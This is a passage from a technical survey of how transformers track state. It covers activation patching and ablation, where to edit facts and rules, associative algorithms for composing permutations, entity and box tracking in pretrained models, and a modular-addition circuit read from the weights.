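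These rates are hard to interpret because the multiplication in step 2 uses the correct transition table. For example, a neuron in a parity model might be equally active on all four pairs and always raise the logit of the token 1 and lower that of the token 0. Its two largest products would be for (0, 1) and (1, 0), the pairs that lead to state 1. The neuron would get a perfect score even though its activation carries no information about parity. A successful assignment could therefore reflect a neuron's output weights alone.

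Other results, based only on activations, suggest that the neurons are selective. Of the neurons most active on a given prompt, 79.7% belonged to the correct state, but these made up only 25.3% of all the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues take the low share to mean that the model uses partly different neurons at different steps. If so, the model holds several partial copies of a table that is the same at every step. However, counting only the most active neurons would also lower the share.

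They also defined two scores that compare the sets of active neurons, $N_p$ and $N_{p'}$, on two prompts:

$$\text{Compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}, \qquad \text{Distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}.$$

Compression applies to prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction to prompts that lead to different states. If one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 2 to 5, they share three of five neurons, so compression is 0.6 if the states are the same and distinction is 0.4 if they differ. A model that represents only the resulting state would score 1 on both, since the same neurons would respond regardless of how the model reached that state. The averages were close to 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues found similar results for the other two groups and for a larger GPT-2, and describe the model as having recovered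 the finite automaton.

### What the last MLP receives

High scores on both measures show that the neurons in the last MLP respond to the new state. These scores are also a reason to doubt that this MLP computes the new state by itself.

Suppose that each neuron added one number that depended on the input to another that depended on the old state, and became active when the sum exceeded a fixed threshold. In $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, a neuron for state 30 should be active on $10+20$ and $5+25$, which both give 30, and inactive on $10+25$ and $5+20$, which give 35 and 25. Its total input would therefore have to be more than twice the threshold over the first two pairs and at most twice the threshold over the last two. But the two totals are equal because they include the same four contributions, so no such neuron can exist. This is the argument that ruled out an additive solution to parity, applied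 to a single neuron.

A neuron that responds cleanly to one resulting state therefore needs to receive activations in which the old state and the current input already interact. An earlier MLP could produce this interaction, and so could normalisation or token-dependent attention patterns. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with the computation starting before the last MLP. On $A_5$, compression and distinction were also close to 1 in the second-to-last MLP, and the share of neurons they could assign to states rose over the last three MLPs. The last MLP may contribute most to the correct logit because it completes a computation spread across several layers.

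### Skipped steps, wrong states and longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the mechanism still worked under less tidy conditions. One test shows clearly that the model reads the states it has written. Accuracy barely changed when they altered written states other than the latest one, but fell to 0.017 when they altered the latest. In a group, different old states always lead to different new states for the same input, so a model that applies $F$ to the latest written state must get the next state wrong when that written state is wrong. A model that recomputed the state from the inputs would have been unaffected.

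Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896, but it also changed the mechanism. In the retrained model, the last layer also attended to the position of the previous written state, where the model had computed the correct $q_{i-1}$ one step earlier. Blocking this attention made the correct new state almost unreadable after the last MLP, but made little difference in a model trained without errors. The retrained model thus gets the old state partly through a value-output path, while the original model gets it from the latest token.

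In another test, the training data left out some intermediate states at random. Probes then found $q_{i+1}$ and $q_{i+2}$ as well as $q_i$ at the final position, with the later states appearing in deeper layers. Suppressing $q_i$ removed nearly all trace of $q_{i+1}$, so the model seems to apply the rule in one layer and again in a later layer. A transformer runs each layer only once per pass, so it must hold the rule, or enough of it for these steps, in more than one layer.

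Longer inputs caused the most errors. A model trained on up to 20 inputs got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 86.8% at length 22, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. The neurons for the correct state also became less active at steps beyond the training length. The table itself may still have been intact, because an intact table will activate the neurons for the wrong state if attention delivers the wrong input.

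### Three networks that patching can't tell apart

Patching the output of an MLP tests everything that led to that output at once. For the last MLP, and leaving normalisation aside, the contribution to the logits is

$$g(hW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}\,W_U,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream that the MLP reads. Replacing the MLP's output with one from another prompt swaps the product $g(hW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$ and leaves $W_U$ in place. Replacing all the neuron activations instead gives exactly the same logits, because the output is a linear function of them. Neither experiment can divide the rule among the input weights, the output weights and the unembedding.

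Editing the unembedding, the value-output path or the MLP can reverse the small parity network's rule, as described in the section on constructions. In all three edited networks, the logits depend only on the MLP's result, $y$. Copying $y$ from a prompt with the other answer therefore always flips the output. Copying the head's output from a prompt with the other input bit also always flips it. Both patches have the same effect in all three networks, even though the reversal is in different matrices.

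Patching can still rule out some explanations. If replacing an MLP's output never changed the answer, and no other component compensated, the new state could not depend on that MLP. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the late MLPs they studied carry information about the new state and that the model uses it. The results don't show which matrices computed that information from the two arguments.

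### Interactions between components

A next-state function spread over several blocks depends on how the blocks work together, and patching one block at a time is a poor way to study that. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions it can miss. Summarise the outputs of two components by the numbers $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the second reads from the first, so that normally $b = a$. Both are 0 on the original prompt. Now compare two possible mechanisms for the model's output:

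$$y = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = b + a(b-a).$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the first component | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the second component | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the first, hold the second fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only the last intervention distinguishes the two. Ordinary patching omits it because the second component recomputes its output whenever the first one changes. The problem grows with the number of components. For polynomial mechanisms up to degree 3 with linear connections, single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible mechanisms undetermined when there are two components and 71.4% when there are five.

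In Kadu and colleagues' experiments on real models, patching a single component always revealed at least some of the interaction. But in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction they predicted from the connection showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both components together as when they patched only one. Interactions can also be small. When they directly tested two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

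For a state-tracking model, the corresponding experiment would patch the outputs of all the heads that fetch $m_i$ together, so that none could compensate for another. It would then keep the new head outputs in place and measure the effect of patching a late MLP.

Patching and ablation can also give conflicting results for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching any one component can reverse a decision even though ablating any one component does not. Suppose that two components each add −0.5 to a score, and the model answers "no" when the total is negative. Removing either one leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing either one with a contribution of +1 from another prompt gives +0.5, which reverses the answer.

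### The choice of replacement

Every patch or ablation needs a replacement value, and the measured importance of a component depends on that value. In $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, let the old state be 10 and the input 20, so the answer is 30. A second prompt could make the answer 35 by changing either the input to 25 or the written state to 15. If only the input changes, patching the first MLP at the input's position can have a large effect. But if only the written state changes, patching that MLP has no effect, because the written state comes later in the sequence, so the MLP's output is the same in both runs. A fair comparison between the parts of the model that handle the two arguments should therefore use both kinds of prompt.

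Ablation usually replaces a component's output with zero, its average output or its output on a random prompt. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), each of these replacements removes information the model needs (deletion) and can also insert misleading information (spoofing). Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributes.

Suppose the parity network's logits were ten times larger, so that the token 1 gets $10y$ and the token 0 gets $10(1-y)$. Setting $y$ to 0 makes the model always answer 0 with high confidence, and its average loss is about 5.0. Setting $y$ to its average, 0.5, makes the two answers equally likely, and the loss is 0.69. Both replacements remove everything the MLP had computed and leave accuracy no better than chance, but judged by loss, the MLP looks about seven times as important when $y$ is set to 0 as when it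 is set to its average.

Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. The test used GPT-2 small and sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as replacing the component's output with its average, and 17.7% as much as replacing it with the output from a random prompt. Most of the component's apparent importance under the usual methods was therefore due to spoofing.

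It was 88.9% of the damage from prompts that changed only the names, so a carefully matched prompt, if one exists, avoids much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues took their replacements from other valid prompts. This avoids the artificial values of zero ablation, but a patched MLP can still conflict with what the rest of the model has computed.

A component can also be important without being specific to the rule. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and MLPs that five language models relied on for each of six tasks. Removing the components for one task typically reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing the components for another. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one of their two methods for finding the components and 5.4 with the other. The sets overlapped heavily and shared many MLPs. Removing individual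 neurons caused much more task-specific damage, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

Patching a late MLP in a state-tracking model could have a large effect just because the MLP helps produce outputs in general. A copying model with the same inputs and states would be a useful control. If patching its late MLPs had just as large an effect, the effect in the state-tracking model would not be evidence that the late MLPs there hold the next-state function.

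### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Even if an MLP holds a rule, changing that MLP may not be the best way to change the rule. The standard warning about this comes from work on facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, introduced in the first section, examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. The researchers ran causal tracing on each fact, edited the fact with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the output weights of one MLP, and compared the tracing results with the editing results.

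The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the tracing results added 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change. But ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain among the other layers. Tests with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, are more informative. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the most that tracing added in any of them was the further 3.2% mentioned in the first section.

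The researchers suggest that a fact could be stored in any of many layers and happens to be in some of them. An edit to another layer can override what the model has already retrieved. On this view, tracing may correctly identify where information about a fact appears during a run but be little help in deciding where to edit the fact.

Later studies mostly support the warning. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris and found the strongest effect at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit overlapped with those that tracing identified but did not match them exactly. They chose which layers to edit by directly measuring how well the edits worked.

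*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that methods based only on a model's output, including causal tracing, often led to edits no better than training the whole model. The researchers got better results by looking for an intermediate step. To change which sport the model said an athlete plays, they used probes to find the MLPs where information about the sport first appeared, and trained only those. These edits carried over to multiple-choice questions much more often than the others and were harder to undo. When the researchers retrained edited models on half of the original answers, up to 63% of the other half came back in models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models edited at the MLPs found with probes.

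Guo and colleagues attribute this to output-based methods favouring the components that extract an answer and put it into the right form, and missing those that look it up. The same concern applies to the 72% figure for the last MLP in Zhang and colleagues' model, since it also measures an effect on the output. Probing each layer for a state that already depends on both arguments would better show where the model first combines them.

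The advantage largely disappeared when the edit made every athlete in one sport a golfer, and most choices of weights worked about equally well. That edit only relabels an answer, as reversing the parity rule does.

### From facts to rules

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested tracing and editing on 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule appeared as a formula, a verbal description and a numerical instance. One edit changed the geometric mean from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$, so that the geometric mean of 16 and 9 became 5 instead of 12.

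Tracing gave different locations for the different forms. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and instances in layers 13 to 15. Three other models showed the same order. The researchers then edited the early layers for formulas and descriptions and the middle layers for instances. To isolate the choice of layers, one can compare two versions of their method that both edited the three forms separately:

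| Model | Measure | Usual layers | Layers chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Applying the rule to numbers | 50.58% | 63.92% |
| Qwen2-7B | Consistency across forms | 82.50% | 84.88% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Applying the rule to numbers | 35.50% | 40.42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Consistency across forms | 42.25% | 44.25% |

Tracing seems to have helped, mainly with numerical instances. This is compatible with the result for facts, because Wang and colleagues used average tracing results to choose layers for a whole class of prompts, whereas the earlier study asked whether the results for a particular fact predicted how well an edit to it would work. Wang and colleagues also compared their layers with only one standard range, so other layers might have worked just as well. The edit for an instance trains the model to give a particular numerical answer, so it may partly store worked examples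 instead of changing a procedure.

These rules also differ considerably from a next-state function that a model applies at every step. The warning probably applies in part to such functions, depending on the change. For a relabelling, such as reversing parity, the best place to edit need not be where patching has the largest effect. For a change like the one from copying to parity, fewer places may work, and patching might be a better guide. One could test this on Zhang and colleagues' model by patching each block, then training each block separately on both kinds of change, and comparing how patching and training rank the blocks.

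## Tracking state inside a single forward pass

A model that writes out its states applies the next-state function once for each state it generates. If a model has to answer immediately, every update must happen within one pass through its layers, and the network might not contain anything like $F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$.

The most direct approach is for each layer to apply $F$ once, but a longer input then needs a deeper model, as the first section noted. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) adds that each new state sits deeper in the network than the last, where shallower layers at later positions can't access it. Such a model would also need a separate copy of $F$ in every layer, because layers don't share weights. Retraining one MLP would then change the rule for only one step.

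### Composing the updates first

A model can get around this by working out the combined effect of several inputs before it knows the starting state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) treats each input $x$ as a function, $F(\cdot, x)$, that maps old states to new ones. Neighbouring functions can be composed in any grouping, as long as their order stays the same.

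Take four reorderings of three objects. The code 231 means that the object in first place moves to second, the one in second place moves to third, and the one in third place moves to first. Let the inputs be

$$x_1 = 213, \quad x_2 = 231, \quad x_3 = 132, \quad x_4 = 213.$$

Applying the four permutations to ABC one at a time gives BAC, CBA, CAB and finally ACB. This takes four applications of $F$, and each uses the output of the one before.

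A network can do the same work in two layers. In each layer, every position combines its own partial product with the one covering the inputs just before it:

| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | $x_1$ = 213 | $x_1$ = 213 |
| 2 | 231 | $x_1x_2$ = 321 | $x_1x_2$ = 321 |
| 3 | 132 | $x_2x_3$ = 321 | $x_1x_2x_3$ = 231 |
| 4 | 213 | $x_3x_4$ = 231 | $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ = 132 |

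In the second layer, the last position combines 321 with 231. The first object goes to third place and then back to first, the second stays in second and then goes to third, and the third goes to first and then to second. The result is 132, or ACB, as before. Each layer doubles the number of inputs a partial product can cover, so eight inputs need three layers and 100 need seven.

Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can track state in a single forward pass for any rule with finitely many states, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. In their construction, attention heads bring two partial products together and an MLP composes them.

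After layer 1, the last position holds 231, which represents the combined effect of the last two inputs on any arrangement, not a state of the system. For reorderings, this distinction makes little difference to the table a network needs, because states, inputs and partial products all belong to the same group, and one multiplication table with 36 entries covers them all.

It matters more for the polynomial rule, $F(s,x) = sx+1$ modulo 11. Applying $x_1$ and then $x_2$ turns $s$ into $x_1x_2s + x_2 + 1$, which usually doesn't match the effect of any single input. Partial products have the form $as+b$, so there are up to 121 of them, and a table for composing any two has 14,641 entries, compared with 121 for $F$. A network that worked this way would have to represent what each input does, but it would not have to store a table of old states and inputs anywhere.

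Extra width can replace depth, but the network needs a lot of it. A layer that handled ten reorderings of three objects at once, without using any structure in the problem, would have to distinguish about 60 million combinations. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) found that two-layer networks that compose a whole sequence at once need a width exponential in its length.

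Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 update rules. On sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy for every finite rule. But accuracy dropped on longer sequences. On parity, it also dropped when the number of 1s was unusual, as one would expect if the model had learned to count. They did not try to identify the algorithm each network used.

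### Four algorithms and how to tell them apart

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on sequences of 100 reorderings of three objects (the group $S_3$) or five objects ($S_5$). At every position, the model had to predict the product of the reorderings so far, without receiving its earlier predictions as input. Most of the experiments fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 12 layers.

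They considered four algorithms:

- The *sequential* algorithm adds one input per layer.
- The *parallel* algorithm handles all the inputs in a fixed number of layers. This is possible for three objects but, given the usual conjecture in complexity theory, not for five.
- The *associative* algorithm combines partial products in pairs, as in the example.
- The *parity-associative* algorithm first works out permutation parity, which needs only a count of the odd reorderings, and then finds the rest of the state associatively.

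To distinguish them, Li and colleagues used *prefix patching*. They took a clean sequence and a corrupted one that differed only in its first input. While the model processed the corrupted sequence, they restored the clean activations at one layer, at every position up to some point. Let $\text{LD}$ be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The score is

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

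which is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean answer and 0 if it does nothing.

In the example with four inputs, suppose that $x_1$ is corrupt. Before layer 1, restoring position 1 is enough. After layer 1, restoring only position 1 no longer helps, because the last position reads $x_1x_2$ from position 2 in layer 2, so the restored prefix must include position 2. After layer 2, the last position already holds its answer, so the prefix must cover all four positions. The length of the necessary prefix doubles with each layer.

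Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the state, and its parity, from each layer at the last position. The algorithms predict different results:

| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Improves linearly with depth | Improves linearly or stays flat |
| Parallel | Short up to a fixed layer, then the whole sequence | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
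| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Improves exponentially | Improves exponentially, if parity is readable at all |
| Parity-associative | Doubles if the two answers have the same parity; otherwise soon becomes the whole sequence | Improves exponentially | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |

### What the trained models did

With both three and five objects, the models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data sometimes ended up in different groups.

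Several kinds of measurement support dividing the models into two groups. In the parity-associative models, patching gave different results for pairs of sequences with the same parity and pairs with opposite parity, as predicted. Parity became readable in the early layers of these models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative models. The parity-associative models also had early-layer heads that attended mainly to odd reorderings. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it clearly preferred odd inputs. On three objects, the top score was 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in an associative one. On five objects, the top scores were 83.6% and 5.9%.

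In the associative models, the strongest attention links formed a tree, with links in later layers connecting positions farther apart. The tree was untidy, and Li and colleagues suspect it was several overlapping trees, since the model has to produce an answer at every position.

They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. This is almost inevitable for long sequences, because a 12-layer model can't apply 100 updates at one per layer. The result is more informative for short sequences, where the models had enough layers to run the sequential algorithm. It is also more informative for the parallel algorithm on three objects, which the models could have used in theory.

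The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and they converged faster. In the parity-associative models, the predicted state became unreliable at a length where its parity was still correct. When Li and colleagues trained five models on progressively longer sequences, all five mastered 25 inputs, but only the associative models mastered the next stage of 50 inputs.

A short period of earlier training could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models normally split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Models first trained to predict only the parity of the state learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Models first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, in which some reorderings tended to occur together, always learned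 the associative algorithm. Training first on random documents made no difference, so the effect came from the patterns of co-occurrence.

Prefix patching replaces the whole residual stream at a layer, so these experiments locate the computation by layer and position but not by weight matrix. Li and colleagues describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm.

Composing two reorderings, like computing parity, is not additive, so heads with fixed attention patterns can't do it alone, and MLPs are the obvious candidates. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel on the same input, so the MLP can't use what the heads in its own layer fetch. If MLPs do the composing there, the heads must fetch a partial product in one layer and an MLP in a later layer must compose it. Each composition would then depend on matrices in at least two layers,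 and a long sequence would require several compositions.

Not every trained transformer reuses one procedure in this way. In experiments with five objects, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found signs that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. Such a model would have no single set of weights that implements the rule.

### Partial knowledge of the state

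A model's mistakes can also provide evidence about whether it updates a state step by step. Suppose that a model doing the three-object task tracks only the position of object A. It can update this one step at a time, because the new position depends only on the old one and the next input. But it can't summarize segments of the input separately and then combine the summaries. In the example, the first two inputs move A to the third position. The same kind of summary for the last two inputs gives only where they send an object that starts in the first position, so it can't be used to find where A ends up. Parity can be computed either way, because the parities of two segments can be added.

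*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves in general that if a summary can be updated one input at a time, it divides the group into the right cosets of a subgroup, which can be any subgroup. If summaries of segments can be combined, the subgroup must be *normal*, meaning its left and right cosets are the same.

They then trained networks on many groups and looked at which states each network confused. In their survey of standard transformers, every partition of the states came from a normal subgroup. Recurrent networks, which do update a state one input at a time, passed through partitions from both normal and non-normal subgroups during training. On the 60 even reorderings of five objects, all six recurrent networks they examined went through a stage of distinguishing 20 classes of three states, which requires a non-normal subgroup. One transformer also went through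 such a stage, but it had an added connection that fed information from earlier positions back into the model.

This fits the absence of step-by-step simulation in Li and colleagues' models, but it doesn't show that Zhang and Li's transformers composed segments. Most of them seem to have counted how often each input occurred. For even reorderings of four objects, these counts determine which of three classes the final state belongs to. On long inputs, a four-layer transformer identified the right class 99.96% of the time but chose the right state within it no more often than chance, so its overall accuracy was 24.98%. In 28 runs across seven groups, shuffling the inputs, which keeps the counts the same, barely changed the predictions once a sequence was too long for the model to track exactly.

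More training helped little. After five million training updates on all reorderings of four objects, one model could track the exact state for only about nine inputs. In principle, four layers are enough to compose 16 inputs in pairs.

### Which tasks need which kind of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, cited in the first section for what transformers can express, sorts tasks into four levels and gives a programming equivalent for each. The levels come from Krohn and Rhodes's theorem that every finite update system can be broken into basic parts, much as a number can be factored into primes.

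| Level | Kind of update | Example | What a new value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once | let x = 4 | The first write |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite with a given value | x = 4 | The latest write |
| Soluble | Change a variable using its own value | x = x + 5 | The old value and the input |
| General | Copy or swap variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | The values of other variables |

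Copying is at the second level because each input replaces the state. Parity, the polynomial rule and reorderings of three objects are at the third level, and reorderings of five objects are at the fourth.

The paper also tested pretrained models. Two 7-billion-parameter models did well on r-trivial tasks, reached about 90% on aperiodic ones, and did no better than chance on general ones at any length. Four current proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two levels but no better than chance on the other two, at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The proprietary models are reasoning models and had to generate the final state, so their results may not reflect what a single forward pass can do.

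### Boxes and objects in pretrained models

Most of these experiments used models trained specifically on state tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead studies pretrained models on a task in ordinary English. A prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, lists operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

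Tang and colleagues first looked for a running record of all the boxes. They used linear probes on the last token of the prompt to read the location of every object mentioned. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers then asked whether the model worked through that box's earlier states in successive layers. If it did, the box's first state should have become readable in an earlier layer than its last. Instead, all the states were most readable around the same layers, as they were in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once they reach the question.

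The models added an object using attention heads that link it to a box, but removed one by marking the object as removed, regardless of the box. When Tang and colleagues erased this mark at the object's token in CodeLlama-13B's early layers, the model named the object again. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box's number did not have this effect.

This mechanism gives correct answers only if every object appears in one box and stays removed. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted several errors and tested for them. One prompt put a hat in Box 3, told the model to remove the hat from Box 0, and asked about Box 3. Here are the shares of prompts on which the model wrongly left out the object:

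| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't contain the object | 84% | 49% |
| The same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% |
| Object removed, then put into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark corrected many of the errors in the first two situations, with success rates between 59% and 74% at the best layer. The models therefore did not apply a correct next-state function to the boxes, at least for removals.

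There are two reasons not to generalise too far from this. First, every operation in the task names the object it affects, so an object's location depends only on the last operation that mentions it. The task is therefore at the aperiodic level, where retrieval is enough and a model gains little from working through the states in order. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their results differ from Li and colleagues'. Second, the models performed poorly in the format used for the probes. With a single operation on the box in question, Llama-3.1-70B listed its contents correctly 28.8% of the time. Two worked examples in the prompt raised this to 91.3%, but Tang and colleagues did not probe the models in that setting. They restricted their search for earlier states to correct answers, which only partly addresses the problem.

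### A circuit for a single swap

Swapping the contents of two boxes is a harder update because the instruction doesn't name the objects. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied one such swap in two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the items in Boxes S and R and ends with a question about what Box R contains.

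A model could rewrite its record of the boxes as soon as it reads the swap. Or it could keep the original record and, when it reaches the question, look up Box S instead of Box R. Earlier work found that models link each box to its object with a shared label, or binding ID. If R and the rabbit have label 0 and S and the sock have label 1, the model could redirect its search by replacing 0 with 1 and then finding the object with label 1.

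The patching results supported redirection. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, rather than through an updated record of Box R. Patching the end of the prompt also had a stronger effect than patching the end of the swap instruction.

Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of heads mainly determined which position the model attended to. Copying only these heads' attention patterns from a second prompt, in which the answer was in a different position, raised the score of the object at that position in the original prompt (the rabbit) by 6.79. In a control where the second prompt contained different objects, copying the patterns raised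 the score of the second prompt's answer by only 0.26, which indicates that the heads had passed on a position and not the object itself.

The query and key vectors of these heads seem to encode the labels. Shifting the queries from one label to the other made the heads switch to the other box or object in 47% of cases. Shifting the original keys along with the queries should make them match again. This reduced the switching rate to 12%, close to the 6% for a random shift. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In the Llama models, the keys mattered more, and shifting both did not cancel the effect.

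This is the closest of these results to a next-state function in a pretrained model. It involves different matrices from the iteration-head experiments, where the query-key matrices fetched an input and other weights applied the rule. In this case, the swap takes effect by changing what the query-key matrices select, while the objects stay where they were. But Oh and Demberg searched only among attention heads, so an MLP may help to replace one label with the other.

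A single swap also doesn't show how a model would combine several. Suppose the prompt swaps R and S, then S and T, and asks what Box T contains. The rabbit moves from R to S in the first swap and from S to T in the second, so the answer is the rabbit. A model that waited until the question to work this out would have to trace the swaps backwards, from T to S to R. Each additional swap could require more layers, unless the model combined the swaps in pairs, as in the associative algorithm.

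## Reading next-item rules directly from the weights

If a network is small enough, researchers can multiply its matrices together and work out what each product computes, rather than disturbing the network to see what changes, as ablation, patching and retraining do. They have done this most thoroughly for the running-total rule, $F(s,x) = s+x \bmod p$, where $p$ is prime.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. The model reads two numbers, $a$ and $b$, then an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Because the model takes a single step and never reads its answer back, the experiment is about how weights can hold $F$, not how a model would apply it repeatedly. Attention also has to move both arguments to the equals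 sign, not just the input.

### Addition as rotation

Like Zhong and Andreas's random transformers, the model places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds their angles. With $w = 2\pi k/p$ for a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the computation has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these numbers and combine the products into $\cos(w(a+b))$, using the identity given earlier for the random transformers, and
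$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. The MLP's output matrix and the unembedding give each possible answer $c$ the score
$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The last step is linear because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store.

Take $p=5$, $k=1$, $a=3$ and $b=4$. Neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their embeddings are $(-0.809, -0.588)$ and $(0.309, -0.951)$. The second step gives

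$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.809)(0.309) - (-0.588)(-0.951) = -0.809,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (-0.588)(0.309) + (-0.809)(-0.951) = 0.588.$$

This is the point at 144°, where the number 2 is. The scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The model picks 2, which is correct because $3+4=7$ leaves a remainder of 2.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one, but at $k=35$ it scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' main model adds the scores from five frequencies, and only the right answer scores high at all five.

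### What each matrix contributes

The embedding matrix is the easiest to read. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have appreciable strength in it, and the rest of the network makes significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At the network's output, the product $W_{\text{out}}W_U$ converts the activations of the 512 neurons into scores for the 113 answers. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this product with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues found that the neurons' activations along each pattern's direction are well approximated by $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73). Keeping only those directions halved the loss.

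They treat the product $W_{\text{out}}W_U$ as the meaningful object, rather than either matrix alone. The residual connection around the MLP made no difference to accuracy in this model, so almost everything the unembedding uses comes through $W_{\text{out}}$, and there is no nonlinear step between $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_U$. Dividing the rule between these two matrices is therefore as arbitrary as dividing it between a head's value and output matrices.

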